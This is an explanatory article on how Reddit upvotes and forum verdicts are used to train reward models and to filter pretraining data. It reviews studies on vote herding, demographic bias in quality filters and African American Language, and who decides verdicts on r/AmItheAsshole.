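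Paid raters gave the trained model's replies 4.36 out of 5 for empathy and 4.47 for safety, compared with 2.93 and 3.15 for the original Reddit replies. Votes may not explain the higher scores, though, because the raters scored an off-the-shelf model, GPT-5-nano, about as highly. Kim, Ajit and colleagues also warn that an upvote may reflect "what feels good to bystanders" more than what helps the person in distress.

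### What a vote measures

Votes also depend on earlier votes. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) showed this with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a planted upvote, a planted downvote or neither, so differences in quality could not explain the results.

According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and such comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users corrected them, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the planted votes did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, and that at least some people apparently changed their opinion of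 the comment.

The herding occurred in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, IT, general news or entertainment. This complicates learning norms from votes, because people probably disagree more about appropriate behaviour in politics and culture than in IT.

A similar experiment on Reddit had a rather different result. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, randomly assigned 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no vote. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% but did not clearly raise the average score of comments. A downvote lowered the average score of comments by 37%. Reddit ranks comments by score, so an early downvote may push a comment down, where fewer people see it. The site that Muchnik and his co-authors studied did not rank comments this way.

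SHP's timing rule does not remove this effect. Suppose two equally good comments would each have reached a score of 40, but a stray downvote holds the earlier one to 25. SHP would record the later comment as better only because of that downvote. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that independent votes might have produced different labels, and they suggest training only on pairs in which one comment has at least twice the other's score. That would exclude this example, where the ratio is 1.6. In their test on the cooking forum, it improved accuracy on all but the most lopsided pairs.

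The headline-only voting reported in *Consumers and Curators* matters less here because it concerns posts. Participants cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts, and people voting on a comment can normally see its full text. Position in the list is probably a bigger problem. Participants were about four times as likely to interact with the first post in a list as with the tenth, and Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default. A low score may therefore mean only that few people scrolled far enough to see the item.

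Even careful readers may reward comments that moderators would not. The Engaging News Project's *10 things we learned by analyzing 9 million comments* reports that *New York Times* moderators rejected comments with profanity, while readers recommended partisan and uncivil ones. In a more extreme case, readers of r/AskHistorians upvoted Holocaust denial before the subreddit's moderators became strict.

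### What highly upvoted comments have in common

Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, studied what communities reward. They sampled 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all with scores in the top 5% for their subreddit. They gave the language model GPT-4o each comment, the comment it answered and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords that might explain the comment's popularity. They grouped similar keywords into 64 categories for 2016 and 72 for 2022, including one for comments that GPT-4o labelled as not deserving their upvotes.

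| How widespread the value was | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60 of the 80 subreddits | Humour, relatability, concision | Humour, relatability |
| Between 20 and 60 subreddits | 13 values, including empathy and nostalgia | 20 values, including accuracy and authenticity |
| Fewer subreddits | 47 values, including inclusivity and safety | 49 values, including resilience and dissent |

Humour appeared in 42% of the comments and relatability in 48%. In 2022, humour emerged as a value in every subreddit studied except r/legaladvice, even in r/AskHistorians, where moderators remove jokes. Some differences between communities follow their rules. "Personal" was not among the values in r/science or r/legaladvice, which prohibit personal anecdotes, but it was in r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum centred on women's perspectives. Values also changed over time. On r/2007scape, a forum about an online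 game, "agreement" appeared only in 2016 and "critical perspective" only in 2022.

GPT-4o's labels are a useful description of the upvoted comments, but they don't establish why people voted as they did. Goyal and colleagues told GPT-4o that each comment had received many upvotes, and they didn't ask it to label low-scoring comments for comparison. If people on Reddit joke constantly, humour would appear in unpopular comments too. Two people checked 160 of the comments and found that 77% of the values GPT-4o had extracted were present.

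Goyal and colleagues did include low-scoring comments when they tested existing measures of prosocial behaviour, which were programs that rate how supportive, agreeable and polite a comment is. They combined the three ratings into one and tested whether it predicted which comments scored highly. In most subreddits with a statistically significant result (76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022), more prosocial comments were less likely to score highly. In a few, including r/aww and r/science in 2016, they were much more likely to. A reward model trained on votes from the first group of subreddits could learn to rate the ruder of two replies higher.

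Goyal and colleagues also report that the prosociality measures fail to capture 82% of the values on average. They counted a value as captured if the measures rated at least a quarter of the comments showing it as highly prosocial, meaning more than one standard deviation above the mean. If the ratings followed a bell curve, only about 16% of comments would reach that threshold, so a value unrelated to prosociality would be expected to fall short of a quarter. With a lower threshold, the measures would have captured more values. The negative relationship with scores is better evidence that communities often upvote comments for reasons other than kindness.

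Outright abuse was rare among the popular comments. GPT-4o flagged 135 of the 16,000 as comments that should not have been upvoted, including 83 for offensive language or personal attacks. But the researchers had excluded comments that moderators removed, so the 83 are only the offensive comments that voters upvoted and moderators left up.

### The case for votes, and three separate faults

Votes have several advantages over paid ratings. They are far more plentiful. Wang and colleagues drew 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, while HelpSteer2, a carefully annotated set of human judgments they used for comparison, has about 7,000. People also vote without a researcher asking them to, so the wording of a survey cannot steer their answers. Voters often know the setting, too. Regulars on r/AskEngineers are more likely than a typical paid rater to notice that a proposed beam is too thin, and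 regulars on a support forum know which well-meant phrases its members are tired of hearing. The steady improvement at spotting planted errors suggests that a model can learn from this expertise. This advantage of expertise shrinks when a forum attracts a large outside audience, as r/AskHistorians did.

Developers who use votes to define appropriate behaviour still have three faults to deal with, and correcting one does not correct the others. The first is that the voters are unrepresentative. Besides the gaps within the United States, the Stanford researchers note that Reddit users come disproportionately from developed, Western and English-speaking countries. More votes from the same users would measure their preferences more precisely but would not make the sample more representative. Because the votes are anonymous, developers cannot simply give extra weight to underrepresented voters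 and would have to recruit people from the missing groups and ask them.

Even representative voters might upvote a reply because it is funny or already popular. If votes reflect something other than appropriateness, the developer has to change what people are judging. Kim, Ajit and colleagues did this in a second round of training, using 675 pairs based on raters' scores for qualities such as empathy and safety, and report modest improvements. A site could also hide scores until people have voted. Glenski and Weninger describe an earlier experiment by Wu and Huberman in which opinions followed regular patterns when people could not see previous ratings, but tended to be either neutral or polarised when they could.

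Pooling votes from communities with opposed norms can lead a model to violate one community's norms, even if every vote is sincere and every community is fairly represented. Suppose members of a support forum prefer the reply with a personal story in 80% of 50,000 pairs, while members of a legal forum do so in 20% of 10,000. In the pooled data, the personal story wins 70% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the forums will recommend personal stories in both, against the legal forum's preference. Models can often infer the forum from the question, which limits the problem, and SHP's selection of subreddits with similar aims reduces it further. The pooling in Askell and colleagues' data is riskier because it combines relationship advice with science and creative writing.

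The remedy for pooling votes is to keep each one attached to its community, either by giving the model the community's name or by fitting a separate model to each community, as density-based alignment and the VASTU toolkit do. A model fitted to r/legaladvice alone could learn to leave out the anecdotes, but the people who vote there would still set its standard for a good answer.

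## Upvotes used to select text for training

Reddit votes have also helped developers choose which web pages language models learn from. Before a developer trains a model on people's preferences, the model learns from an enormous amount of ordinary text. Using votes to select that text can affect people who have never visited Reddit, because a developer may discard their pages for not resembling the ones Reddit users liked.

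OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI kept a page if the post linking to it had a score of at least 3. Posts start at 1, so a net two upvotes from other users were enough. Because the threshold was so low, the people who posted links probably influenced the collection more than the voters did. Many voters won't have read the page, since Reddit users often vote on the headline alone.

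OpenAI did not release WebText, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open replica, OpenWebText. 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sources were British and American news outlets such as the BBC and the *Guardian*. The links tended to come from busy subreddits such as r/politics and r/news. The paper cites 2016 figures in which 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Pew's 2026 survey found a much smaller gender gap, but the earlier audience chose the pages in WebText.

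### How a quality filter is trained

WebText could include only pages that someone had posted on Reddit. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI also used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of spam and boilerplate. OpenAI trained a program called a quality filter to select the better pages.

The filter is a classifier like the ones trained on removed comments, but the developer labels whole collections instead of individual pages, using a reference collection as the positive examples and a random sample of the web as the negative ones. In their replica of GPT-3's filter, Gururangan and colleagues used 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as positive examples, and 240 million words from Common Crawl as negative ones. The classifier gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights on a page, and converts the total into a score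 between 0 and 1, using the same formula that converts a reward model's outputs into a probability.

When a classifier is trained on equal numbers of pages from the reference collection and the web at large, and is trained well, its score for a kind of page is roughly a / (a + b), where a is how common that kind is in the collection and b is how common it is on the web. A kind of page that is three times as common in the collection as on the web scores about 0.75, and a kind that the collection lacks scores close to 0, however well written it is. The score therefore measures resemblance to the collection, and calling it "quality" assumes that the collection is a good standard.

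OpenAI sampled pages according to these scores, so a low-scoring page still had some chance of being included. By contrast, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, kept only the top 10% of pages. They trained their filter on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, taken from high-scoring posts on r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit for simple explanations, and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses.

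They chose the filter by training models with 7 billion parameters on differently filtered data and comparing the results. "Core" is the average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/explainlikeimfive and OpenHermes | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
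| r/explainlikeimfive and OpenHermes | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| r/explainlikeimfive and OpenHermes | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, similar to GPT-3's | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2, a newer set of pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Reddit votes helped select the positive examples for both the best and the worst filter on Core, so upvotes alone do not seem to explain the best filter's success. Its positive examples are mostly direct answers to questions or instructions, which may matter more than the votes, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the Reddit posts from that of OpenHermes. The MMLU scores are too close to guessing to be very informative.

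A strict cut-off can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in the share of pages kept. Suppose the scores of two groups of pages follow bell curves of the same width, with group B's average half a standard deviation below group A's. A cut-off that keeps half of group A's pages keeps 31% of group B's, while one that keeps 10% of group A's keeps only 3.7% of group B's.

Li and colleagues used their filter to build a public dataset, DCLM-Baseline, and trained their own 7-billion-parameter model mainly on it. They report that the developers of OLMo 2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and Nemotron-CC (a training dataset) have since built on their benchmark or methods. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and found that most recent developers do not release their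 filtering code or results. This makes it hard to say how many other models depend on votes in this way.

### Whose writing scores well

People who write web pages rarely state their income or education, so it is difficult to test whose writing a filter keeps. Gururangan and colleagues therefore used American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data for the surrounding area. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and scored each with their replica of GPT-3's filter. They then tested which characteristics predicted a school's average score, using the 968 schools with sufficient data.

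| Difference between schools, other factors held equal | Change in average score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural rather than entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public rather than private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The model predicts a gap of nearly 15 points (6.9 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 1.8) between two hypothetical public schools. One has 250 students and is in an entirely rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The other has 2,000 students and is in an entirely urban county where 65% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Individual schools vary widely around these predictions, since the factors together explain only 14% of the variation in scores.

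Much of the gap may come from what students write about. Among opinion articles, those entirely about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The comparison between schools did not control for topic, so rural students may score lower partly because they write more about local events and less about national politics. In that case, the filter would be selecting more by subject than by prose quality, but the training data would still include less of these students' writing.

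Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the filter's scores tracked other recognised standards of quality, which makes a gap between schools harder to defend. Articles from factually unreliable news sites scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, examiners' marks correlated only weakly with the filter's scores (r = 0.12), and the essay question predicted the scores far better. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays tended to score lower than non-fiction.

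*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied a much wider range of writers, using what people say about themselves. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the occupations, other social roles and places mentioned there. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six were quality filters, including one trained on pages linked from Reddit, and four were programs that identify English.

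The quality filters trained on reference texts acted partly as topic filters, so they removed the pages of different occupations at different rates. Filters that don't use reference texts can do the same. The rules designed for DeepMind's model Gopher, which check features such as a page's length, repetition and use of symbols, removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers', perhaps because designers' sites rely on pictures. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% of pages in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Programs that identify English can also remove English pages from countries where it is not the main language, because they assign each page a single language.

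### African American Language

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for African American Language in the training data. This variety of English has its own grammatical features, such as the habitual "be" in "he be driving". Many, but not all, African Americans use it, as do some other people. Deas and colleagues compared it with White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia.

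They ran an automatic detector of African American Language, developed on Twitter posts, over 12 public training corpora. It labelled the smallest share of documents, 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages that they treated as a baseline. In the other corpora, the share ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which its developers had filtered relatively little. These percentages cannot be compared directly with African Americans' share of the population, since many people who speak the variety write mainstream English online.

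The detector is not very reliable. Three annotators who speak African American Language and had studied linguistics or a related field read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out from C4, a widely used corpus of web pages. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts the detector gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

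Much of the text that the annotators did recognise represented the variety poorly. In the version of C4 used for training, they thought 51% of these texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be by a person at all. Some came from companies imitating the variety on social media. The annotators judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to produce, although they barely agreed on these two questions. At least 12% of the documents that the detector had labelled in this version of C4 shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics. Adding more text of this kind could make a model better at caricaturing the variety.

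Deas and colleagues tested whether filters were responsible for the low numbers by running 16 of them on equal numbers of texts labelled as each variety, all from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts labelled as African American Language. These included toxicity filters, which can pick up dialect bias from the labels in their training data. Two of the three exceptions were trained to recognise text like Wikipedia's, and the discussion doesn't name the third.

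The third exception could therefore be the r/explainlikeimfive filter, so the count of 13 does not show how that filter behaved. But two other vote-based filters took all their positive examples from pages linked on Reddit. Since only one exception is unidentified, at least two of these three filters must have scored White Mainstream English higher.

DCLM-Baseline provides indirect evidence about the r/explainlikeimfive filter. Li and colleagues started with web pages cleaned using RefinedWeb's rules and kept the 10% that the filter ranked highest. The detector labelled about 0.01% of the resulting documents as African American Language, compared with 0.12% in RefinedWeb. If the pages were otherwise like RefinedWeb's before filtering, the filter kept about 10% of all documents but less than 1% of those labelled as African American Language. The pages weren't entirely alike, because Li and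 colleagues used a different program to extract the text.

If most of the documents labelled as African American Language are false alarms, its true share of the corpora is even lower than reported, unless the detector also misses many examples. But false alarms weaken the evidence about filters, because a filter is right to remove a false alarm such as a list of rappers' names. The test of 16 filters used only texts to which the detector gave a probability of at least 80%, the range in which the annotators confirmed the fewest texts in C4. The texts labelled as African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, so any filter that favours longer texts would give them lower scores.

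Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on texts from sources chosen because they contain the variety. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of real conversations than song lyrics or tweets. This test had no mainstream English for comparison, so it does not measure bias between the varieties. The results suggest that filters are only part of the problem, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter.

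### The defence from benchmark scores

Developers can reply that they choose filters by how well the resulting models perform. Li and colleagues found that human quality judgments were of limited use in identifying good training data, so they kept the filter that produced the best-performing models. Their final model scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with less than a sixth of the training compute. Without such a filter, a developer would have to spend much more for the same result or release a weaker model, which users would notice.

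That is a good reason to use some filter, but benchmark scores can show a loss only in the kinds of language the benchmarks contain. Deas and colleagues argue that common benchmarks probably contain little African American Language because they draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions. They did not measure this, but if they are right, a developer could remove every document in African American Language without lowering the scores used to choose the filter.

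The gains may also have little to do with the reference collection's style. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, found that filtering with a classifier improves performance on tasks but does not necessarily make a model better at predicting the reference texts. Training on the filtered web pages could work better than training on the reference texts, even when there were plenty of them. As the title suggests, a filter may help mainly by removing junk. If so, developers could perhaps use a broader reference collection and keep most of the benefit. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of reference texts still matters, since changing the positive examples moved the Core score by up to 6 points.

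The missing experiment is to train two models on data that differs only in how much African American Language the filter removed, then test how well each understands people who use that language. Testing understanding matters more than testing whether the models can write in it, because earlier research cited by Deas and colleagues found that African American users preferred chatbots to reply in mainstream English. Li and colleagues list fairness as an area for future work.

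### Bias from votes and bias from other reference texts

The school newspaper results do not isolate the effect of Reddit votes, because pages linked from Reddit made up only a third of the positive examples. Gururangan and colleagues note that the other two sources are also biased: Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and less likely to come from rural areas, and American and British writers dominate the book collection. Replacing the Reddit pages with more Wikipedia articles might not help the rural schools.

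To isolate the effect of votes, a researcher has to change only the filter's positive examples. Stranisci and Hardmeier did this with two filters modelled on GPT-3's, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on OpenWebText. They applied both to web text from 2024 that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and calculated how much text each filter removed, broken down by the gender and origin of the person mentioned. The "post-colonial" origin category covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in Western ones.

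| People mentioned | Removed by Wikipedia filter | Removed by OpenWebText filter |
|---|---|---|
| Western men | 15.1% | 44.6% |
| Post-colonial men | 17.2% | 42.6% |
| Western women | 12.7% | 33.1% |
| Post-colonial women | 11.2% | 33.4% |

The OpenWebText filter removed about three times as much text as the Wikipedia filter, although that difference depends on the cut-off as well as the examples. The choice of examples also affected which groups had more mentions removed. The Wikipedia filter removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men, while the OpenWebText filter did the reverse. Both filters removed more mentions of men than of women. This doesn't contradict the evidence that both sites' authors are mostly male, because the filter results describe the people mentioned on the pages, not the people who wrote them.

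Neither filter was much use for removing harmful text. The OpenWebText filter removed about 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful, so flagged sentences were more likely than average to be kept. Developers who want to exclude abuse need a separate filter, which can be biased even if it doesn't rely on votes or reference texts. For example, the developers of C4 removed pages containing any word on a list of banned terms. Judging by the counts that Deas and colleagues report, this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American Language.

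Developers could try to correct for such losses by keeping the top 10% of pages within each variety of English instead of the top 10% overall. But they would need to know which variety each page is in, and the detector Deas and colleagues used was wrong more often than right. Collecting text from people who speak each variety, with their consent, would be slower but would not depend on a detector.

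## Who decides the verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole

Members of the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole vote on explicit moral verdicts, so a high score there is easier to interpret than one on an ordinary comment, which people may have liked for many reasons. Someone describes a conflict from their own life, such as a quarrel with in-laws at a wedding, and asks whether they behaved badly. Commenters reply with a tag: "you're the asshole", "not the asshole", "everyone sucks here" or "no assholes here". A fifth tag asks for more information. Members are supposed to upvote the verdicts they agree with and keep downvotes for spam and off-topic comments.

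*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that r/AmItheAsshole has 2.8 million visitors a week. Developers have used the forum's verdicts to train and test models. Researchers usually merge the four main tags into two, counting the poster as "at fault" if the verdict is "you're the asshole" or "everyone sucks here", and "not at fault" otherwise.

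### How one comment becomes the verdict

Eighteen hours after someone posts, a bot labels the post with the verdict from the highest-scoring comment. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) and *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) both describe this rule. The rule doesn't count how many commenters gave each verdict, so the label can contradict most of them.

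| Comment | Verdict on the poster | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Not at fault | 500 |
| B | At fault | 300 |
| C | At fault | 250 |
| D | At fault | 40 |
| E | Not at fault | 20 |

The bot adopts comment A's verdict and labels the poster not at fault. Counting the comments would put the poster at fault by three to two, and adding up the scores for each verdict would do the same by 590 to 520.

Researchers have used all three methods, sometimes without noting that they differ. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes the forum's rule as a sum of upvotes for each tag, which conflicts with the other two accounts. Betti and colleagues describe the top-comment rule but use summed scores in their analysis. Two datasets built from the same posts could therefore record different verdicts for some of them,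 most often where the community was divided.

The bot also gives a post the same label whether the top comment won narrowly or everybody agreed. Chen and colleagues preferred to count comments, partly because votes tend to accumulate in favour of the official verdict. But counting comments leaves out everyone who votes without writing, and Goglia and colleagues found that about half of the comments contain no verdict.

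Nguyen and colleagues report that 55% of posts in 2019 were labelled "not the asshole", down from 65% in 2018.

### Who the judges are

Reddit does not disclose who votes, so nobody outside the company can describe the people who vote a comment to the top. Commenters are easier to study because many have posted about their own conflicts, and posters often give their age and gender, as in "29F".

In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) searched 456,200 posts for users' ages and genders. They kept a user only if a text-matching rule and a language model extracted the same age and gender. This left 105,376 users, of whom 72,921 (69%) were women. The median birth year was 1998. They then analysed 126,716 comments from 2018 to 2022 in which these users gave verdicts on other people's posts. Women wrote about 81% of those comments.

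The skew toward women on r/AmItheAsshole runs against the usual view of Reddit as a male site. In Pew's 2026 survey, American men were slightly more likely than women to use Reddit. A developer who assumed that the subreddit shared this skew, and gave women's verdicts extra weight to compensate, would probably make the imbalance worse.

The 81% may be too high because it covers only people who disclosed their gender. Of the 2.4 million users in the data, 1.7 million had commented but never posted, so Hou and colleagues could not identify them. Users who disclosed their details were only slightly more active than other users who both posted and commented, but this does not show whether men and women disclose at the same rate. If a man's comment was half as likely as a woman's to be included in the data, women's true share would be 68%. The true split would be even only if a man's comment was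 less than a quarter as likely to be included. Most commenters therefore seem likely to be women, though the size of the majority is uncertain.

Other estimates also suggest a female majority. Betti and colleagues found that women wrote 65% of the posts from 2014 to 2020 for which they could identify the poster's gender. De Candia's *Modeling the boundaries of social norms online* (2021) put the share at 54% in an earlier sample that ended in 2019. The forum may have become more female over time, but the researchers also used different methods to identify gender.

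The broadest description of the forum's users comes from an August 2019 survey of more than 15,000 of them. A journalist ran the survey with the moderators' help for the VICE article *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides If You're the Asshole*.

| Characteristic | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Female | 63% |
| White | Over 80% |
| Living in North America | Over 68% |
| Living in Europe | 22% |
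| Aged 18 to 34 | 77% |
| Aged 45 or over | 3.4% |
| Centre-left, left-wing or far left | About 75% |

Respondents chose to take part in the survey, and some studies have found that women are more likely than men to complete surveys. One moderator suspected that the "angry, disaffected teen boys" he often dealt with had skipped this one.

Just over half of the survey's respondents had never posted or commented. They can still vote, so the people who decide which comment wins may differ from those who write the comments. A simple correlation in the survey weakly suggests such a difference. Respondents as a whole cared most about harm and fairness, but those who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they enjoyed passing judgment in public. The survey did not test whether these people's verdicts were harsher.

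### Commenters favour posters like themselves

An unbalanced pool of judges affects the verdicts only if different groups judge differently. Hou and colleagues tested whether commenters were more lenient towards posters of their own gender. Their model controlled for the commenter's and poster's gender and age, and for the post's topic, length and score. A general tendency for women to be kinder than men, or for people to be kinder to women, would therefore not count as favouritism. The model also accounted for differences in how much blame posts attracted and how harsh commenters were.

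Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to find the poster not at fault if they shared the poster's gender (95% confidence interval 2.54 to 3.81). Overall, commenters found the poster not at fault in about 70% of comments.

The effect depended on the other party's gender. When the poster and the other party were of different genders, commenters who shared the poster's gender were 5.4 percentage points more likely to give a favourable verdict. When the two were of the same gender, there was no detectable effect (−0.29 points, interval −1.54 to 0.95). Commenters therefore seem to side with their own gender in disputes between men and women, rather than being more forgiving of it in general. These results come from 71,887 comments in which the other party's age and gender were clear, and they exclude verdicts that blamed everyone or no one.

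Age had a smaller effect. Commenters were about 1 point more likely to find the poster not at fault each time the ratio between their ages narrowed by a factor of 1.5. The median commenter was 26. A commenter of that age would be roughly 2 points less likely to find a 58-year-old not at fault than another 26-year-old, because 58 is a little over twice 26, or about two factors of 1.5. The effect was stronger among younger commenters and no longer statistically significant among 38-year-olds.

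These figures can be used to estimate how much the forum's gender imbalance matters. If women write 81% of the comments, a woman who posts has an 81% chance of sharing her gender with any given commenter, compared with 50% in a balanced pool. A balanced pool would therefore lower the expected share of comments in her favour by 0.31 × 3.18, or about 1 point, and raise a man's by the same amount. In a dispute between a man and a woman, the change would be 0.31 × 5.4, or about 1.7 points.

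A shift of 1 percentage point rarely changes a majority verdict. It would flip the verdict on a woman's post only if the community was almost evenly split, for example if 50.5% of comments in her favour became 49.5%. But a model may be trained or tested on many posts, and in the close cases a balanced pool would tend to favour men slightly more than the present one does.

The estimate assumes that additional male commenters would behave like the present ones, but men who choose to comment on a mostly female forum may be unusual. It also covers only gender. Hou and colleagues did not study politics or location, although respondents to VICE's survey were at least as lopsided in both, with about 90% living in North America or Europe. A more international pool might well change the verdict by far more than 1 point on a question such as how much adult children owe their parents.

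### Is the forum harder on men?

Several studies have found that men receive harsher verdicts. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), Botzer, Gu and Weninger trained a classifier on r/AmItheAsshole comments to recognise whether a comment blames the poster. The classifier was right 89% of the time on that forum. They applied it to the top-scoring comments on r/relationships and r/relationship_advice, where posters have to state their age and gender. On r/relationships, it labelled 35% of judgments of men as negative, against 27% of judgments of women. On r/relationship_advice, the figures were 33% and 27%. The odds of a negative judgment also rose slightly with the poster's age, by less than 1% per year.

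That study is weak evidence about r/AmItheAsshole itself, because the verdicts came from other forums and a classifier inferred them. De Candia used r/AmItheAsshole's own tags, on about 10,000 posts, and also found harsher judgments of men. But the difference was statistically significant in only two of the five age groups she divided posters into, 21 to 23 and 27 to 70.

Betti and colleagues found a much larger gap in 33,421 posts from the forum. Men's odds of being judged at fault were 2.21 times women's. Overall, 22% of posters were judged at fault, so this works out to about 31% of men and 17% of women.

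But men and women may post about different things. If men more often describe situations in which they behaved questionably, the community would find them at fault more often even if it judged similar stories the same way. The gap could then disappear once researchers compare similar posts, as it did for YouTube comments.

To test whether this explained the gap, Betti and colleagues paired men's stories with similar stories by women. They used a language model to convert each story into a list of numbers, then matched stories that had close numbers, were on the same topic, and had writers within five years of each other in age. A second model estimated from the text how likely the writer was to be male, and paired stories had to have similar estimates. While training this model, the researchers randomly swapped words such as "wife" and "husband" so that it could not rely on them.

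In 699 pairs, men were still 6 points more likely to be judged at fault (interval 2 to 10). But some pairs were poor matches. Five people who knew the forum read a sample of 100 pairs and rated how similar the situations were. The difference was 3 points and not statistically significant in the pairs they considered similar, compared with 30 points in the dissimilar pairs. The researchers concluded that the community's judgments are not biased by gender, except perhaps in stories about friendship and relationships, where men were judged more harshly.

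The two findings are compatible. Men receive harsher verdicts on average, and this seems to be largely because they post different stories. Betti and colleagues suggest that men may be more willing to share stories in which they behaved questionably, while women more often use the forum for support. Consistent with this explanation, the raters judged that male posters had caused more of the events they described.

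Differences between the stories probably explain most of the gap, but a bias of a few points remains possible. The estimate for similar pairs is based on only about 60 pairs, and its interval, from −10 to 16 points, includes the whole original gap of about 14 points. The estimate from the 699 pairs is more precise, but the poor matches among them probably inflate it.

Hou and colleagues' results suggest a bias of about that size. If women write 81% of the comments, favouritism alone gives female posters an advantage of (0.81 − 0.19) × 3.18, or about 2 points. Betti and colleagues could not have detected an effect this small in their similar pairs. They also had to assume that every post is judged by a random sample of the same people, and they acknowledge that men might be more lenient towards other men. The exception they found for friendship and relationships may reflect the same favouritism,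 if many of those stories are about disputes between men and women.

The raw gap between verdicts on men and women matters to anyone using the verdicts as data, even if the judges are fair. A model that learns from the verdicts may treat the words "my wife" as a sign of guilt, because the men who write them describe bad behaviour more often. It could then judge a man more harshly than a woman who did the same thing.

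### Do commenters follow the majority?

A verdict backed by a thousand people means less if most of them followed the first few. Chen and colleagues tested how easily other people's verdicts sway a reader. They recruited 2,159 adults through an online research platform and showed each two of 135 conflicts from the forum. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence. Some then saw what percentage of the forum's commenters had agreed and disagreed with them, but not the arguments. A control group instead did an unrelated task about the post's topic. Everyone then answered again.

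A judgment counted as weakened if the participant switched verdicts or became less confident. This happened to 5.3% of judgments in the control group and 15.9% among participants who saw the split. The rate was 27.3% among those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9% among those in the majority. Seeing the split could also make people more confident. Confidence rose in 25.9% of judgments that were not already at the maximum, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

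Two other groups saw how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, and one of them also saw the split. Judgments weakened in 10.6% of cases when participants saw only certainty and in 12.1% when they saw both. In the group that saw both, participants were more likely to hold firm when commenters on their own side sounded confident, but the other side's confidence had no clear effect.

The 15.9% overstates how many people changed sides, since it includes those who only became less sure. Chen and colleagues also chose mostly divisive conflicts. In 105 of the 135, at least 30% of commenters had taken the minority view. Still, the effect is impressive because participants were responding privately to a bare percentage from strangers, with no reputation at stake. The experiment did not address whether their second answers were any better.

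On the forum itself, the evidence for conformity is much weaker. Goglia and colleagues compared comments written before and after the bot revealed the verdict at 18 hours in 4,695 discussions. On average, disagreement stayed about the same after the reveal, whereas conformity should have reduced it. The changes were small and mixed. Newcomers gave the same verdict slightly more often than expected from the earlier trend when it concerned only the poster, but less often when it was that everyone or no one was at fault. The share of comments without a verdict rose in every case.

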